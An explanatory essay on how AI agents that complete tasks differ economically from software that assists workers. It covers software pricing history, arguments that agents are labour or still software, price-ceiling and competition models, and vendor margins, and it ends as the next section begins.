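# How AI agents that complete tasks differ economically from software that assists workers

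## Software that assists and software that finishes the task

Firms use business software to pay staff, keep accounts, track customers, write documents and design products. Nearly all of it has been a tool that helps a worker do a task. An accountant with a spreadsheet works faster than one with a paper ledger, but still does the accounts. Software companies now also sell AI agents, which carry out the steps of a task themselves by operating other software, and stop when the task is done or when they hand it back to a person. A firm that buys an agent is buying the kind of work it used to pay employees to do. Whether that makes the agent more like an employee or just a more capable program affects what it should cost, what its vendor is worth and how many people its buyer later hires.

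The difference is easier to see against the older ways of selling software, because vendors built their prices and contracts around the tool.

### From the box to the subscription

In the mid-1950s nobody sold programs as products. A firm with a mainframe computer got its programs from the manufacturer, swapped them with other users or had its own staff write them, and contractors soon offered to write programs to order. *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (Campbell-Kelly, 1995) dates the rise of the package, one program sold to many customers, to the late 1960s. By then computers had outgrown what most firms could afford to program for themselves. In 1967 the contractor Informatics launched Mark IV, an early kind of database program, for $30,000, which "astounded" customers who were used to getting software free. It had sold 44 copies by late 1968.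 That December IBM announced that it would price its software separately from its machines, and customers began to think of programs as something to buy. By 1973 Mark IV had 600 installations.

With the arrival of personal computers, packaged software was sold in boxes in shops. Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet launched in 1983, retailed at $495 and sold 850,000 copies in eighteen months. About 35,000 products were then competing for the 200 or so places in a typical computer store, and some 40% of the Lotus price went into advertising. The customer pays once for a lasting licence to shelf software like this. The similar term "shelfware" means software that a firm has paid for but does not use, whether a package nobody installed or surplus subscriptions.

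Large customers usually paid a yearly maintenance fee on top of the single payment. Software Memories' *Software delivery and pricing*, an industry history, puts that fee at 10% of the licence price or less in the early years and 20–22% later. Cusumano (2008) found in *The Changing Software Business* that licence fees were declining and revenue was shifting towards maintenance and other services.

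Software-as-a-service (SaaS) replaced the permanent licence with a subscription. The vendor runs the program on its own computers, and the customer uses it through a web browser. Salesforce began selling software for managing customer records this way in February 2000. According to Salesforce's *Form S-1* (2003), filed before it sold shares to the public, subscription revenue depended mainly on the number of paying subscribers and the price of a subscription. Contracts typically ran for 12 to 24 months, customers could cancel only for cause, and the company generally collected payment in advance. MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* gives the early prices as $65 per user per month for a medium-sized business and $125 for a large one. One named person's right to use such a product is called a seat, and the seat became the usual unit of pricing.

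Older vendors later moved toward subscriptions too. Adobe's subscription revenue rose from $299 million in the quarter to August 2013 to $547 million in the same quarter of 2014, while its product revenue fell from $582 million to $349 million (Adobe, 2014).

### Why both suited a tool

Software sold in a box and software rented by the seat have the same cost structure. A program is expensive to write and costs next to nothing to copy. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, the economist Varian treats a high fixed cost and a near-zero marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) as the "baseline case" for information goods, though this combination is rare among physical goods.

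In its early years, Salesforce could add many subscribers at little extra cost. Between October 2002 and October 2003 its paying subscribers rose by 62%, from 69,245 to 111,866. Its cost of providing subscriptions and support rose by less than 5%, from $5.3 million in the nine months to October 2002 to $5.6 million in the nine months to October 2003. Subscription and support revenue in the later period was $59.0 million, which gives a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of about 91%. Salesforce also sold consulting and training, which people have to deliver, and there it spent $6.3 million to earn $7.0 million, a margin of about 10%. The difference between these margins is a fair illustration of the gap between selling software and selling labour. Much of the disagreement about agents is over where they fall in that gap.

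Because serving a customer costs so little, a vendor can set its price by what the customer will pay. For a tool, that amount depended roughly on how many people it helped. It was hard to measure how much more a salesperson sold with a good customer database, so vendors used the number of users, which was easy to count, as a proxy for value.

Vendors also charged by other units. *Commercial Software Licensing*, a set of US defence training slides, prices software for an example organisation of 500 people by five units, none of which measures work done: $150,000 by named user, $180,000 by simultaneous user, $216,000 by processor, $160,000 by site and $145,000 for the whole enterprise.

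That left the buyer with most of the risk that the tool would do no good. Salesforce cited a study in which AMR Research interviewed 80 customers that vendors of customer-management software had offered as references. Of their projects, 12% never went into use, 47% ran into serious trouble getting staff to use the software, and another 25% worked but delivered no value. Salesforce was competing with installed software, so it had reason to pick unfavorable numbers. But its own guarantees were modest. A few customers had agreements that entitled them to credits, or to leave, if the service was down too often, and none had ever used them. The agreements covered only downtime, so customers still bore the risk that the software wouldn't increase their sales.

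Vendors sold finished work before software came in boxes. Firms such as Automatic Data Processing were running other companies' payrolls before IBM's landmark mainframe of 1964–65, and Software Memories notes that they charged by the unit of work, such as the number of paycheques. Their customers bought a finished payroll and did not use payroll software themselves. Vendors of AI agents propose to extend this kind of deal from payroll, which is about as regular as office work gets, to tasks that vary from one case to the next.

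### What makes something an agent

Assistants and agents differ in who carries out the steps, who decides that the task is done, and who answers for the result. An assistant need not use AI; an accountant's spreadsheet is one example. Suppose a customer writes to a shop asking for a refund. An AI assistant (vendors often say "copilot") might summarise the complaint and draft a reply. A support worker still looks up the order, decides whether the claim is fair, sends the money and closes the case, and if the refund was a mistake, the manager knows whom to ask. An agent given the same message finds the order in one program, issues the refund in another, writes to the customer and closes the case without an employee going through the steps. If the request falls outside the agent's limits, it passes the case to a person.

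*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these systems, describes delegation in similar terms. A requester states what should be done, the agent does it, and a person or a program checks the result against the request. The survey calls the agent "accountable for the result", which is true only in the sense that its work is checked. A program cannot lose its job or pay damages, so either the buyer or the vendor pays for a mistake, depending on their contract.

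It can also be hard to say when a task is done. Xu and colleagues separate work that ends at delivery from work that stays open afterwards. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding systems, counts a task as complete if the agent's repair passes a set of software tests. In a company, the same repair may still need a colleague's approval, and a later event may reopen it, so an agent can finish everything in its instructions while the firm still lacks what it wanted.

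The distinction is therefore one of degree. The definition in *Work Agents* is wide enough to include a plain question-answering system, so long as someone has delegated the answering and checks the answers. Commercial products overlap too. OpenAI offers ChatGPT, mainly for conversation, and Codex, which is designed for programming and can inspect files, run commands and change documents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all employees or contractors of OpenAI, measured the share of turns (a turn is one request and the response to it) that used at least one external tool in the week before 11 June 2026. The share was 60.3% for Codex and 21.9% for ChatGPT, so each product sometimes used tools and sometimes did not. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy. A chatbot may run a search just to answer a question, and some delegated work needs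 few tools.

### How far use has moved

Codex had more than five times as many weekly users on 1 June 2026 as on 1 January, but its share of use depends heavily on the measure. Among people who had used either product in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts. Codex's share was larger when measured by output in tokens, the small units of text that models read or write and that vendors use to meter computing. It produced 16.5% of the two products' combined output for individuals, 63.3% for organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. The staff have unlimited use and know the product unusually well, and Johnston and colleagues do not treat them as typical. The business accounts are probably a better guide to where other firms stand.

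People also delegated bigger tasks. The share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, by the study's estimate, rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These users were trying to hand over a day's work, whether or not the agent did it well.

These are one vendor's figures about its own products. OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests on to more than 400 models from many developers, has data across vendors. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly concerned with job postings, uses OpenRouter's records and counts a token as agentic if it belongs to a response that ends with the model calling an external tool. The agentic share of tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 21.5% in December, 53.9% in April 2026 and 76.8% in September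 2026, a month for which the data cover 27 days. On OpenRouter, at least, agentic use added to ordinary use instead of replacing it. Total volume grew from 21 trillion tokens a month to 483 trillion over the same period, and the non-agentic part grew from about 20 trillion to 112 trillion.

The series needs some care because OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's token use, and it excludes requests sent directly to developers such as OpenAI. The share also varies sharply from month to month, falling from 15.4% in May 2025 to 8.5% in June.

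The bigger problem is that token counts don't measure the number of tasks. In a sample of OpenRouter requests from June to October 2026, the average agent request used about 48,000 tokens and the average coding request about 61,000, while all other requests averaged about 9,500. Agent and coding requests together accounted for two thirds of the sampled tokens, but these averages imply that they made up only about a quarter of the requests. The 76.8% is therefore best read as a measure of where computing goes, since most requests are probably still small.

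However, the vendor's costs depend heavily on what the computing is used for. Salesforce could add 62% more subscribers for less than 5% more cost. A vendor whose agents do twice as many tasks needs about twice as many tokens, so its bill grows with the work unless tokens get cheaper. The table compares agents with the two older ways of selling software. Its last column is the least settled because some agent vendors charge for usage, some charge only for results, and some combine either with a subscription.

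| | Shelf software | SaaS | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is bought | A lasting licence to run a program | Seats, for a fixed term | Tasks carried out, or the computing spent on attempting them |
| When it is paid for | Once, at purchase; large customers add yearly maintenance | In advance, by the quarter or year | As the work is attempted or completed, sometimes within a subscription |
| Cost to serve | Almost nothing for one more copy | Small; about 9% of subscription revenue at Salesforce in 2003 | Computing for every task, more for longer ones, plus any human support |
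| Who does the work | The buyer's employee | The buyer's employee | The agent, with people setting the task and checking the result |
| Who bears failure | The buyer | The buyer, apart from occasional credits for downtime | The buyer if the charge is for usage; the vendor forgoes its fee if the charge is for results |

People who accept the whole table still draw different conclusions from it. Some see agents as labour, because the buyer pays for work it would otherwise have hired someone to do. On this view, the wage is the natural benchmark for the price, and buying an agent can replace hiring a person. Others see agents as still software, which rival vendors can build and sell, so they expect competition to pull the price towards the cost of running the agents, whatever the work used to cost. A third group argues that finishing a task doesn't finish the job, because a job also includes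 deciding what to do, checking the work and answering for it. This group adds that when some steps get faster, the firm still has to wait for the steps that people do.

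## The case that agents are labour sold by the task

The view that agents are labour starts from the observation that companies usually spend far more on people than on the software those people use. A vendor that can do the work can therefore compete for more of that spending than a vendor that can only help with it.

The people who argue this most loudly invest in agents or sell them. The venture capital firm Sequoia owns part of Sierra, which it uses as one of its main examples. Nvidia makes the chips that agents run on, and Salesforce sells its own agents. Their opinions are also not independent, since Sequoia was Nvidia's first outside investor, with $1 million in 1993. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recalled the investment on stage with a Sequoia partner (Citadel Securities, 2025).

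Sequoia set out the idea in *Generative AI's Act o1* in October 2024 and called it "service-as-a-software". Sequoia argued that the move to software-as-a-service had been a $350 billion opportunity, but that agents would let software companies compete for the services market, which is worth trillions. Sierra, for example, sells agents that answer questions from other companies' customers, and it charges for each issue they resolve rather than for each user.

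Huang has made the same argument on a larger scale. In October 2025 he told an audience in Washington that programs like Excel are tools, and that the market for such tools is worth about a trillion dollars. "AI is not a tool. AI is work," he said, according to the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October*, and he argued that it could therefore reach the whole $100 trillion world economy. In the Citadel Securities conversation he said he expected companies to license some digital workers and hire others. By May 2026, in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Building the Dynamo of the Intelligence Age*, he described AI as something people pay by the hour, at $20 or $30. Shifting Moats' *AI-Native Services*, an essay on companies that sell finished work, quotes him as saying "We're displacing labor budget."

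Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, prefers the phrase "digital labor". In *Q3 2025 Salesforce Inc Earnings Call* he called Salesforce the largest supplier of digital labor. On the next quarter's call, in February 2025, he described the market as "much, much bigger than software", according to MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

Both executives also make a smaller claim. Benioff told Kahn (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment*, that agents make people more productive but aren't reliable enough to automate whole jobs. Huang said in July 2026 that AI would kill tasks, not jobs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of Huang's examples in Washington, the programming product Cursor, fits the smaller claim better. Every software engineer at Nvidia uses it. Nvidia keeps the engineers and pays for a licence for each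 of them, which is how companies have long bought tools.

### Selling the work instead of the tool

In March 2026 Julien Bek, an investor at Sequoia, turned the idea into a business plan for founders. Sequoia's *Services* divides AI products into copilots (assistants) and autopilots: "A copilot sells the tool. An autopilot sells the work." A copilot's customer is the professional who uses it. Harvey, for instance, sells to law firms. An autopilot's customer is whoever needs the work done. Crosby drafts non-disclosure agreements for companies that would otherwise send them to an outside lawyer, and WithCoverage sells to the finance chief who needs insurance, bypassing the broker.

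According to Bek, whether an autopilot can take on a piece of work depends on how much of it is "intelligence" and how much is "judgement". Intelligence means applying rules, however complicated. Medical billing is nearly all intelligence, because it involves translating a doctor's notes into codes from a standard set of about 70,000. Judgement means using experience and taste, for example to decide which feature a software company should build next. Bek expects autopilots to take on more of the judgement over time, because a vendor that handles thousands of cases collects data on what good decisions look like.

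Bek would have vendors of agents start with work that companies already outsource. These companies have accepted that outsiders can do the work, have a budget for it and are used to buying a result. They can switch suppliers when a contract ends, whereas replacing employees means reorganising a department. Once established, a vendor can move on to work that the customer's own staff do.

Bek also argues that start-ups selling finished work benefit when AI models improve, because a better model gives them a cheaper and more reliable input. He thereby turns the main threat to AI start-ups into an advantage. A founder who sells a tool has to worry that the next version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, will do the same thing without it. The argument assumes that customers won't use the better model to do the work themselves.

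Bek's estimate of the potential market assumes that six dollars are spent on services for every dollar spent on software, but he gives no source for that ratio. Tunguz, another technology investor, uses salary surveys and spending benchmarks to compare staff and software costs by department. He gets ratios of about 4 to 1 in customer support, 10 to 1 in sales and between 9 to 1 and 25 to 1 in engineering. These ratios cover a department's own staff rather than services, so they can't confirm Bek's figure, but they make it plausible that people cost several times as much as their software.

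Bek's market sizes need similar caution. The essay calls both insurance brokerage ($140–200 billion) and recruitment (over $200 billion) the largest market on its list, but puts management consulting at $300–400 billion. Bek does call the list illustrative.

### The most a buyer should pay

Bek offers no formula for the price of finished work, but the argument implies one. Suppose a company pays W to have people do a task, counting their pay and any software they need. A vendor offers to have an agent do it for a price P. Someone at the company still has to specify the work and check it, which costs R. After checking, the result is right with probability s. A wrong result costs F, so errors cost (1 − s)F on average. The agent is worth buying only if all this comes to no more than the company pays now:

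P + R + (1 − s)F ≤ W

Rearranging gives the highest price the buyer should accept:

P ≤ W − R − (1 − s)F

Bek's example is a company that spends $10,000 a year on QuickBooks, an accounting program, and $120,000 on an accountant to close the books, so W is $130,000. The other three numbers are illustrative: a review cost of $18,000, a 95% chance that the year's books are right, and a cost of $100,000 if they are wrong. Errors then cost $5,000 a year on average, and the ceiling is $130,000 − $18,000 − $5,000 = $107,000.

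That ceiling is almost eleven times what the company pays for QuickBooks. The vendor could charge a third of it and still earn more than three times what QuickBooks does. A copilot that saved a fifth of the accountant's time would be worth $24,000 at most, and only if the company had a use for the time saved.

The formula also makes Bek's point about better models more precise. If a new model raises s to 0.99 and halves the review cost, the ceiling rises to $120,000. The vendor's costs may fall at the same time. Sequoia noted in 2024 that OpenAI's price per token for GPT-4, then one of its leading models, had dropped 98% since its previous developer conference.

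However, W should include only what the company will stop paying. If the agent works inside QuickBooks, the subscription stays and the ceiling drops from $107,000 to $97,000. If the accountant also plans the company's taxes, and half the salary has to stay for that, the ceiling drops again to $37,000. This is a better reason to start with outsourced work than any Bek gives, because a company can cancel a whole contract but can rarely stop paying half of an employee's salary.

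The ceiling also falls as mistakes get more expensive. At the same 95% success rate, raising the cost of an error from $100,000 to $1 million lowers the ceiling to $62,000. At $2.24 million it reaches zero, and the company shouldn't take the agent even for free. Accountants make mistakes too, and a fair comparison adds the expected cost of those mistakes to W. If the accountant would make the same $100,000 error one year in fifty, W rises by $2,000.

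A vendor can raise the most a buyer will pay by taking on some of the risk. Shifting Moats distinguishes companies that sell finished work from those that sell access to an agent by whether they accept responsibility for failure. If the bookkeeping vendor promised to cover the cost of errors, the buyer could pay $5,000 more, but the vendor would expect to pay out the same amount. The vendor gains only if it can prevent errors more cheaply than the buyer can. Sierra takes on less risk because its agent can pass difficult cases to a person, so many failures cost little more than the human reply the customer would have needed anyway.

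### Why the seat stops working

Seat prices relied on the number of users as a rough guide to value. An agent that does the users' work breaks that connection.

*The Digital Payroll* (2026), by Activant, an investment firm that backed a billing company, gives an example from the head of pricing at Intercom, which sells customer-support software and an agent named Fin. Suppose Fin shrinks a support team from 1,000 people to 200. If the vendor charges by the seat, at Activant's figure of $1,200 a year for an ordinary seat, its revenue falls from $1.2 million to $240,000 just when its product is most useful. To keep its revenue the same, the vendor would have to charge $6,000 a seat, which would give the customer another reason to cut seats.

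Activant proposes charging for the work instead. It cites a model by the data firm PitchBook in which $1,200 per seat becomes $10,000 per automated workflow, and describes this as an eightfold increase in revenue per unit, although a workflow and a seat are different units. The vendor in the example would need 120 workflows at $10,000 to replace the revenue from its 1,000 seats, and it is unclear whether a support department has that many to automate.

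Copilot vendors that sell finished work compete with their own customers, a related problem that Bek calls the innovator's dilemma. A company that sells software to law firms can't start drafting contracts for those firms' clients without annoying the firms. Bek sees this as the opening for start-ups that have no such customers to lose.

All this depends on customers employing fewer people who need seats. Benioff has also argued that agents create demand for software, because they use it too. In August 2026 he said that agents' use of Salesforce's applications had risen sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'*). If agents are workers, they may need tools, and a vendor that loses seats could charge for the agents' use instead.

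### Wages are a ceiling and not a market

Estimates of the market for agents usually start from what the world pays for work, but they differ too much to all be estimates of the same thing. Salesforce's *The Key to Tapping a $6T Digital Labor Opportunity* (2025) attributes its $6 trillion to unnamed experts. A week earlier, Benioff had repeated someone else's range of a few trillion to $12 trillion. On the same call, he put Salesforce's AI and data products at a combined $900 million a year. Activant uses $50 trillion for the pay of the world's knowledge workers. Huang's $100 trillion is the output of the world economy, so it includes profits and rents as well as wages.

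None of them is an estimate of what vendors will earn, either. Wages enter the formula through W, which limits the price but doesn't set it. Tunguz expects the ratio of staff to software costs in customer support to fall from about 4:1 to 1:1 within three years. A department that spends $65 on staff for every $17 on software, as in Tunguz's benchmarks, could reach 1:1 by spending $41 on each, which would more than double its vendors' revenue from it. It could also get there by cutting staff costs to $17 and paying its vendors nothing extra, in which case it would keep the whole $48 saving.

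Wages can also understate the market, because some useful work goes undone when people are too expensive. Bek notes that most large companies negotiate seriously only with their top 20% of suppliers. Similarly, Sequoia says firms rarely commission simulated cyberattacks because skilled testers cost so much. The buyer's alternative in these cases is to do without, so W must be replaced by what the work is worth to the buyer. That value will be less than a person would charge, but the volume of work could be large.

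Even where vendors base their prices on wages, they may not do so for long. Activant recommends that new vendors set prices relative to the cost of the labour they replace, but it expects this comparison to stop working once a company has no team left to compare with, or when an agent does something no team could, such as running 400 fraud checks in 50 milliseconds.

The important figure is therefore the share of the old cost that vendors keep. *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview, reports that Sierra charges $5 to resolve a support request that would cost $20 with a human agent, or 25%. The newsletter writer Linas, replying to Bek, puts the share at 3%, with companies spending three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. If agents took over all six of Bek's services dollars, a 25% share would bring vendors $1.50 for every dollar now spent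 on software, and the industry would more than double. A 3% share would bring them 18 cents. Neither percentage is a reliable guide to the whole market, since the first comes from an investor's account of a single company it backs and the second is a newsletter's headline number. But the difference between them matters more to the argument than whether the wage bill is $6 trillion or $50 trillion. The share vendors keep will depend largely on whether competition pushes prices down towards their costs.

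## The case that agents are still software

Executives at established software companies tend to see an agent as one more program, or as a new kind of user of the programs they already sell. SAP, Oracle and Workday take this position, according to Evans, a cloud industry commentator who agrees with them. The head of Atlassian, which sells project-tracking software, wrote in a shareholder letter, "I'm convinced AI is great for Atlassian. Others think software is dead" (quoted in Briefly's *Atlassian swears it can deliver AI without blowing out costs*). Benioff, who also promotes "digital labor", said in August 2026 that people had told him the most advanced AI models would eliminate customer-records software. "Instead, they depend on it," he said, according to Millward's report.

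Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, the month investors blamed its products for a fall in software shares. Its Cowork product lets people build agents that work across programs such as Slack and Gmail. Scott White, who runs Anthropic's products for businesses, told Bousquette (2026), in *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work*, that Cowork can help SaaS companies deliver more value. He said Anthropic was not "trying to own every workflow inside of every tool". Anthropic had reason to reassure software companies, because they buy its models. On the same day, it released ready-made agents for investment banking and equity research.

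Huang's statements support both views. He said "AI is work", but according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools*, he also called the idea that AI will replace software tools "the most illogical thing in the world". The Decoder's *The idea that AI will destroy software is "ridiculous"* reports his reasoning that even a humanoid robot would heat food in the microwave already in the kitchen. But this argument shows only that software will survive, not what an agent will cost, and the two views differ mainly on price.

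### How competition sets a floor

A vendor can't keep charging less than its cost to serve, so that cost sets the minimum price. In the bookkeeping example, the company should pay at most $107,000 a year for the agent. If running the agent costs the vendor $12,000 a year and it has no competitor, it could charge close to $107,000. But suppose a second vendor rents the same AI model, connects it to the same accounting program and offers the same service for $60,000. The first vendor drops its price to $50,000, and each gains by undercutting the other until the price is only a little above $12,000.

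At that price the company pays $12,000 for the agent, $18,000 for checking and an average of $5,000 for errors. It used to pay $130,000, so it saves $95,000 a year, and the vendors get almost none of that saving. If the company's own competitors buy agents too, some of the saving will go to their customers.

The example slightly understates what the vendors can charge, because they also have to pay for writing the software and finding customers. If the price doesn't cover those costs, one of them will eventually leave the market. The vendors' costs may also differ. If the second vendor can't run its agent for less than $20,000, the first can charge just under $20,000 and keep nearly $8,000. Its profit then depends on how much lower its costs are than its nearest rival's, not on the accountant's salary.

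This changes what a better model is worth to a vendor. Bek expects better models to benefit start-ups that sell finished work, and in the earlier example a better model raised the price ceiling to $120,000. But both vendors can rent that model. If it also cuts the cost of running the agent to $8,000, competition pulls the price down to about $8,000, even though the agent is now worth more to the buyer.

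The buyer can also act as the second vendor. If it could build and maintain an equally good agent for $30,000 a year, no vendor could charge it more than that. The Daily Upside notes that Klarna, a payments company, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, have built their own systems for customer records. This is a concern for Salesforce, since a company that can build its own agent may also be able to build a replacement for Salesforce.

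### Cheaper models and their limits

Vendors have more and more models to choose from. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model, which customers can download and run on their own hardware. Ergo passed 65.4% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's. Ergo averaged $1.41 a task, so Opus would cost about $14.

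Ergo is a better buy than Opus only where people can catch and fix its mistakes quickly. Opus costs about $12.70 more per task but succeeds on roughly 20 more tasks in every hundred, so each additional success costs about $64. If a failed task costs the buyer more than that to notice and repair, which is roughly an hour's pay for an American software engineer, Opus is cheaper overall.

Ergo's disadvantage also varies with the type of work. On AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test of professional work, Ergo scored 70.0 and Opus scored 69.5. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Opus scored 60.1. Competition from cheap models should therefore push prices down soonest for short, routine work. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cost $1.58 a task on Amazon's coding test, is already a close rival to Ergo for such work.

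The companies that make the most advanced models may come under pressure to cut prices too. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic has signed $630 billion of computing contracts and can't cancel about 70% of them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time. A supplier that has to pay for its computers either way would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle, so a slowdown in demand could bring steep price cuts.

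That hasn't happened yet. Anthropic earned 69 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, but Sacra reports that Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing, which is a problem of cost rather than price. PitchBook (2026) argues that Anthropic is winning customers on value. It also warns that a low price may reflect either efficiency or a subsidy, and that outsiders can't tell which from a price list. If some vendors rent models below cost, the lowest sustainable price is higher than current prices suggest.

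### What a task costs the vendor

An agent's costs rise with the difficulty of the work because it plans, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again, often dozens of times, and each time it re-reads what came before. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to what the agent has to read. Over ten steps it reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, or 55,000 in total. Over forty steps it reads 820,000, about fifteen times as many tokens for four times as many steps. In general, if each of n steps adds c tokens, the agent reads c × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total.

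A few hard tasks can therefore account for most of the bill. If one task in ten takes forty steps and the rest take ten, the hard ones account for about 62% of the tokens read. A vendor that charges the same price for every task has to factor the hard ones into that price or find a way to turn them down.

Vendors can reduce their computing costs. Wix, which sells tools for building websites, also owns Base44, a product that builds software from a customer's description. MarketBeat reports that Wix expected to cut Base44's costs by storing text the model has already read, grouping requests and choosing a suitable model for each one. New customers cost Wix the most because they use the most computing while first building something. A customer who builds one application and cancels may never pay enough to cover that cost.

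Staff are the vendor's other large expense. Suppose computing for a support request costs 20 cents, and the vendor's staff take over one request in twenty at a cost of $10 each. Staff then add an average of 50 cents per request, two and a half times the computing cost. If the buyer's staff take over instead, this expense moves from the vendor's accounts to the buyer's review cost. Two vendors with equally capable agents can therefore report very different margins, depending only on whose staff take over.

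Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook* estimates gross margins at 50–60% for AI companies and 80–90% for SaaS. This is an investor's estimate, but company results also suggest that AI lowers margins. At the design-software company Figma, gross margin fell from about 92% to 86% during 2025, which Fortune (2026) links to the cost of running AI. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 84%, according to SaaStr, partly because Figma was paying to run trial products that earned nothing. Atlassian expects its margin to fall from 88% to 86.5% in its next financial year, but it is also moving customers from software they run themselves to its own cloud service, so AI may not be the only cause.

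Figma and Atlassian sell AI alongside a large subscription business, which hides much of the AI's cost. That cost is easier to see at Base44. Ynet News' *Wix beats expectations as AI platform Base44 drives 15% revenue growth* reports that Base44's gross margin was close to zero at the start of 2026, and that Wix expected it to be about 60% in the second half of the year after switching to its own model.

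A margin of 60% is still closer to the 91% Salesforce made on subscriptions in 2003 than to the 10% it made on consulting. In that respect agents look like software, though they are more expensive to run. A 60% margin also means that customers pay two and a half times what it costs to serve them. Part of the difference covers development and sales, but prices could still fall some way before they reached the cost to serve.

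### What agents need from existing software

The other main argument for continuity is that agents depend on information and rules kept in existing software. Before an agent can refund a customer, it needs the order, the customer's history and a rule on how much it may pay out without asking. It also has to leave a record of what it did, in case someone disputes the payment. A shop already keeps these things in its sales and support software, while a newly rented model has none of them. Atlassian's agents draw on a store of more than 100 billion items and links between them, according to StatementDog's earnings call transcript, *Atlassian Corp (TEAM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Salesforce presents its customer records as the foundation for running agents safely.

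If this is right, agents shouldn't reduce demand for the systems underneath them. CX Today's *Marc Benioff Maintains “There is No SaaSpocalypse”* reports that Salesforce's seats for sales, service and messaging software rose over the year to mid-2026. MarketBeat (2026) reports that Atlassian customers who use AI coding tools added seats in Jira, its task tracker, about 5% faster than those who don't. The Atlassian comparison is weak evidence that AI caused the growth, because companies that buy such tools may have been growing faster anyway.

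The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about price. If Salesforce holds a company's customer records, it has something a rival can't simply rent, and it can charge agents for access. The two arguments are consistent only if agents become cheap because so many vendors can offer one, while the profit goes to the owner of the records. That would benefit established software companies, but not a start-up that sells only an agent.

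Subscriptions may also survive because buyers dislike unpredictable bills. Intercom charges 99 cents each time Fin resolves a customer's question, and its rival Fini points out that 20,000 resolutions a month would cost $19,800. If a faulty product doubles the number of questions, the bill could double when the company can least afford it. Bessemer Venture Partners recommends a subscription with usage or outcome charges on top. Salesforce has added other options to the usage-based pricing of its agents, according to Channel Dive, and Atlassian still charges per seat. A subscription doesn't restore the old economics of software, though, because a vendor that charges a fixed amount has to absorb the cost of heavy use.

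### What could keep prices above the floor

The two bookkeeping vendors sold identical agents to a company that could switch between them for nothing. Defenders of the labour view can reply that real vendors have data their rivals lack, take responsibility for errors and are hard to replace.

Intercom is a good test of the data argument. Fin ran first on OpenAI's GPT models, later on Anthropic's Claude, and then on Intercom's own model, Apex. These changes show how easily a vendor can switch suppliers. But The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) explains that Intercom made Apex by training an open-weight model on its own data, which competitors don't have. According to Intercom figures reported by VentureBeat, Apex resolves 73.1% of customers' questions, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4.

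A lead of two percentage points in resolution rate can support a large difference in price. Suppose a rival to Fin uses GPT-5.4, resolves 71.1% of questions and charges 49 cents per resolution, the starting price that Fini advertises. Every question the agent can't resolve goes to a person at a cost of $20, the figure given earlier for Sierra's customers. For every hundred questions, Fin saves the buyer two human replies, or $40. The buyer's total cost would be the same with either agent if Fin charged $1.02 per resolution, more than twice the rival's price. If a human reply costs only $5, that break-even price falls to 61 cents. A small advantage in quality is therefore worth most where human work is expensive, so wages have some influence on the price even when vendors compete.

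Experience can also make it cheaper to accept liability. A bookkeeping vendor that knows its agent's record might expect to pay out $5,000 a year for errors. A newcomer with the same model but no track record might have to allow for twice as many errors and charge $10,000 for the same coverage. The established vendor can charge more than $5,000 and still undercut the newcomer, until the newcomer has a record of its own.

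Switching costs protect a vendor less than they first seem to. If setting up and checking a new agent takes $10,000 of staff time, a company that looks only one year ahead will pay its current vendor up to $10,000 more than a rival charges. A company that spreads the same expense over five years will pay only up to $2,000 a year more. Agents may reduce that premium further if they can do some of the setup.

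### Checking the claims against prices

The clearest test is whether prices fall when costs do. When Intercom launched Fin, it spent about $1.20 on each resolution and charged 99 cents, according to TBPN Digest (2025). By May 2025 its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, was calling the margins "very, very healthy". The price was still 99 cents in February 2026. Intercom had kept the savings from cheaper computing, contrary to the two-vendor example. Customers benefited as Fin improved and resolved more of their questions, but they paid for each extra resolution.

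McCabe's forecast could be tested in the same way. He expects companies that build a substantial product around a model to earn SaaS-like margins, and companies that add little to end up charging commodity prices. Fini charges half as much as Fin. If Fin keeps its customers without matching Fini's price, that would support McCabe. If Intercom has to cut Fin's price even though Fin is still the better agent, the case for a price close to cost becomes much stronger.

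Gross margins are harder to interpret, because a low margin can come from fierce competition or from wasteful use of computing. A rising margin doesn't show that competition is weak, either. CTech reports that Wix plans to put much of its savings on Base44's computing into marketing to win customers from rivals. A vendor can therefore use up its savings on competing without lowering anyone's bill, much as advertising once accounted for 40% of the price of Lotus 1-2-3.

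## The case that a finished task is not a finished job

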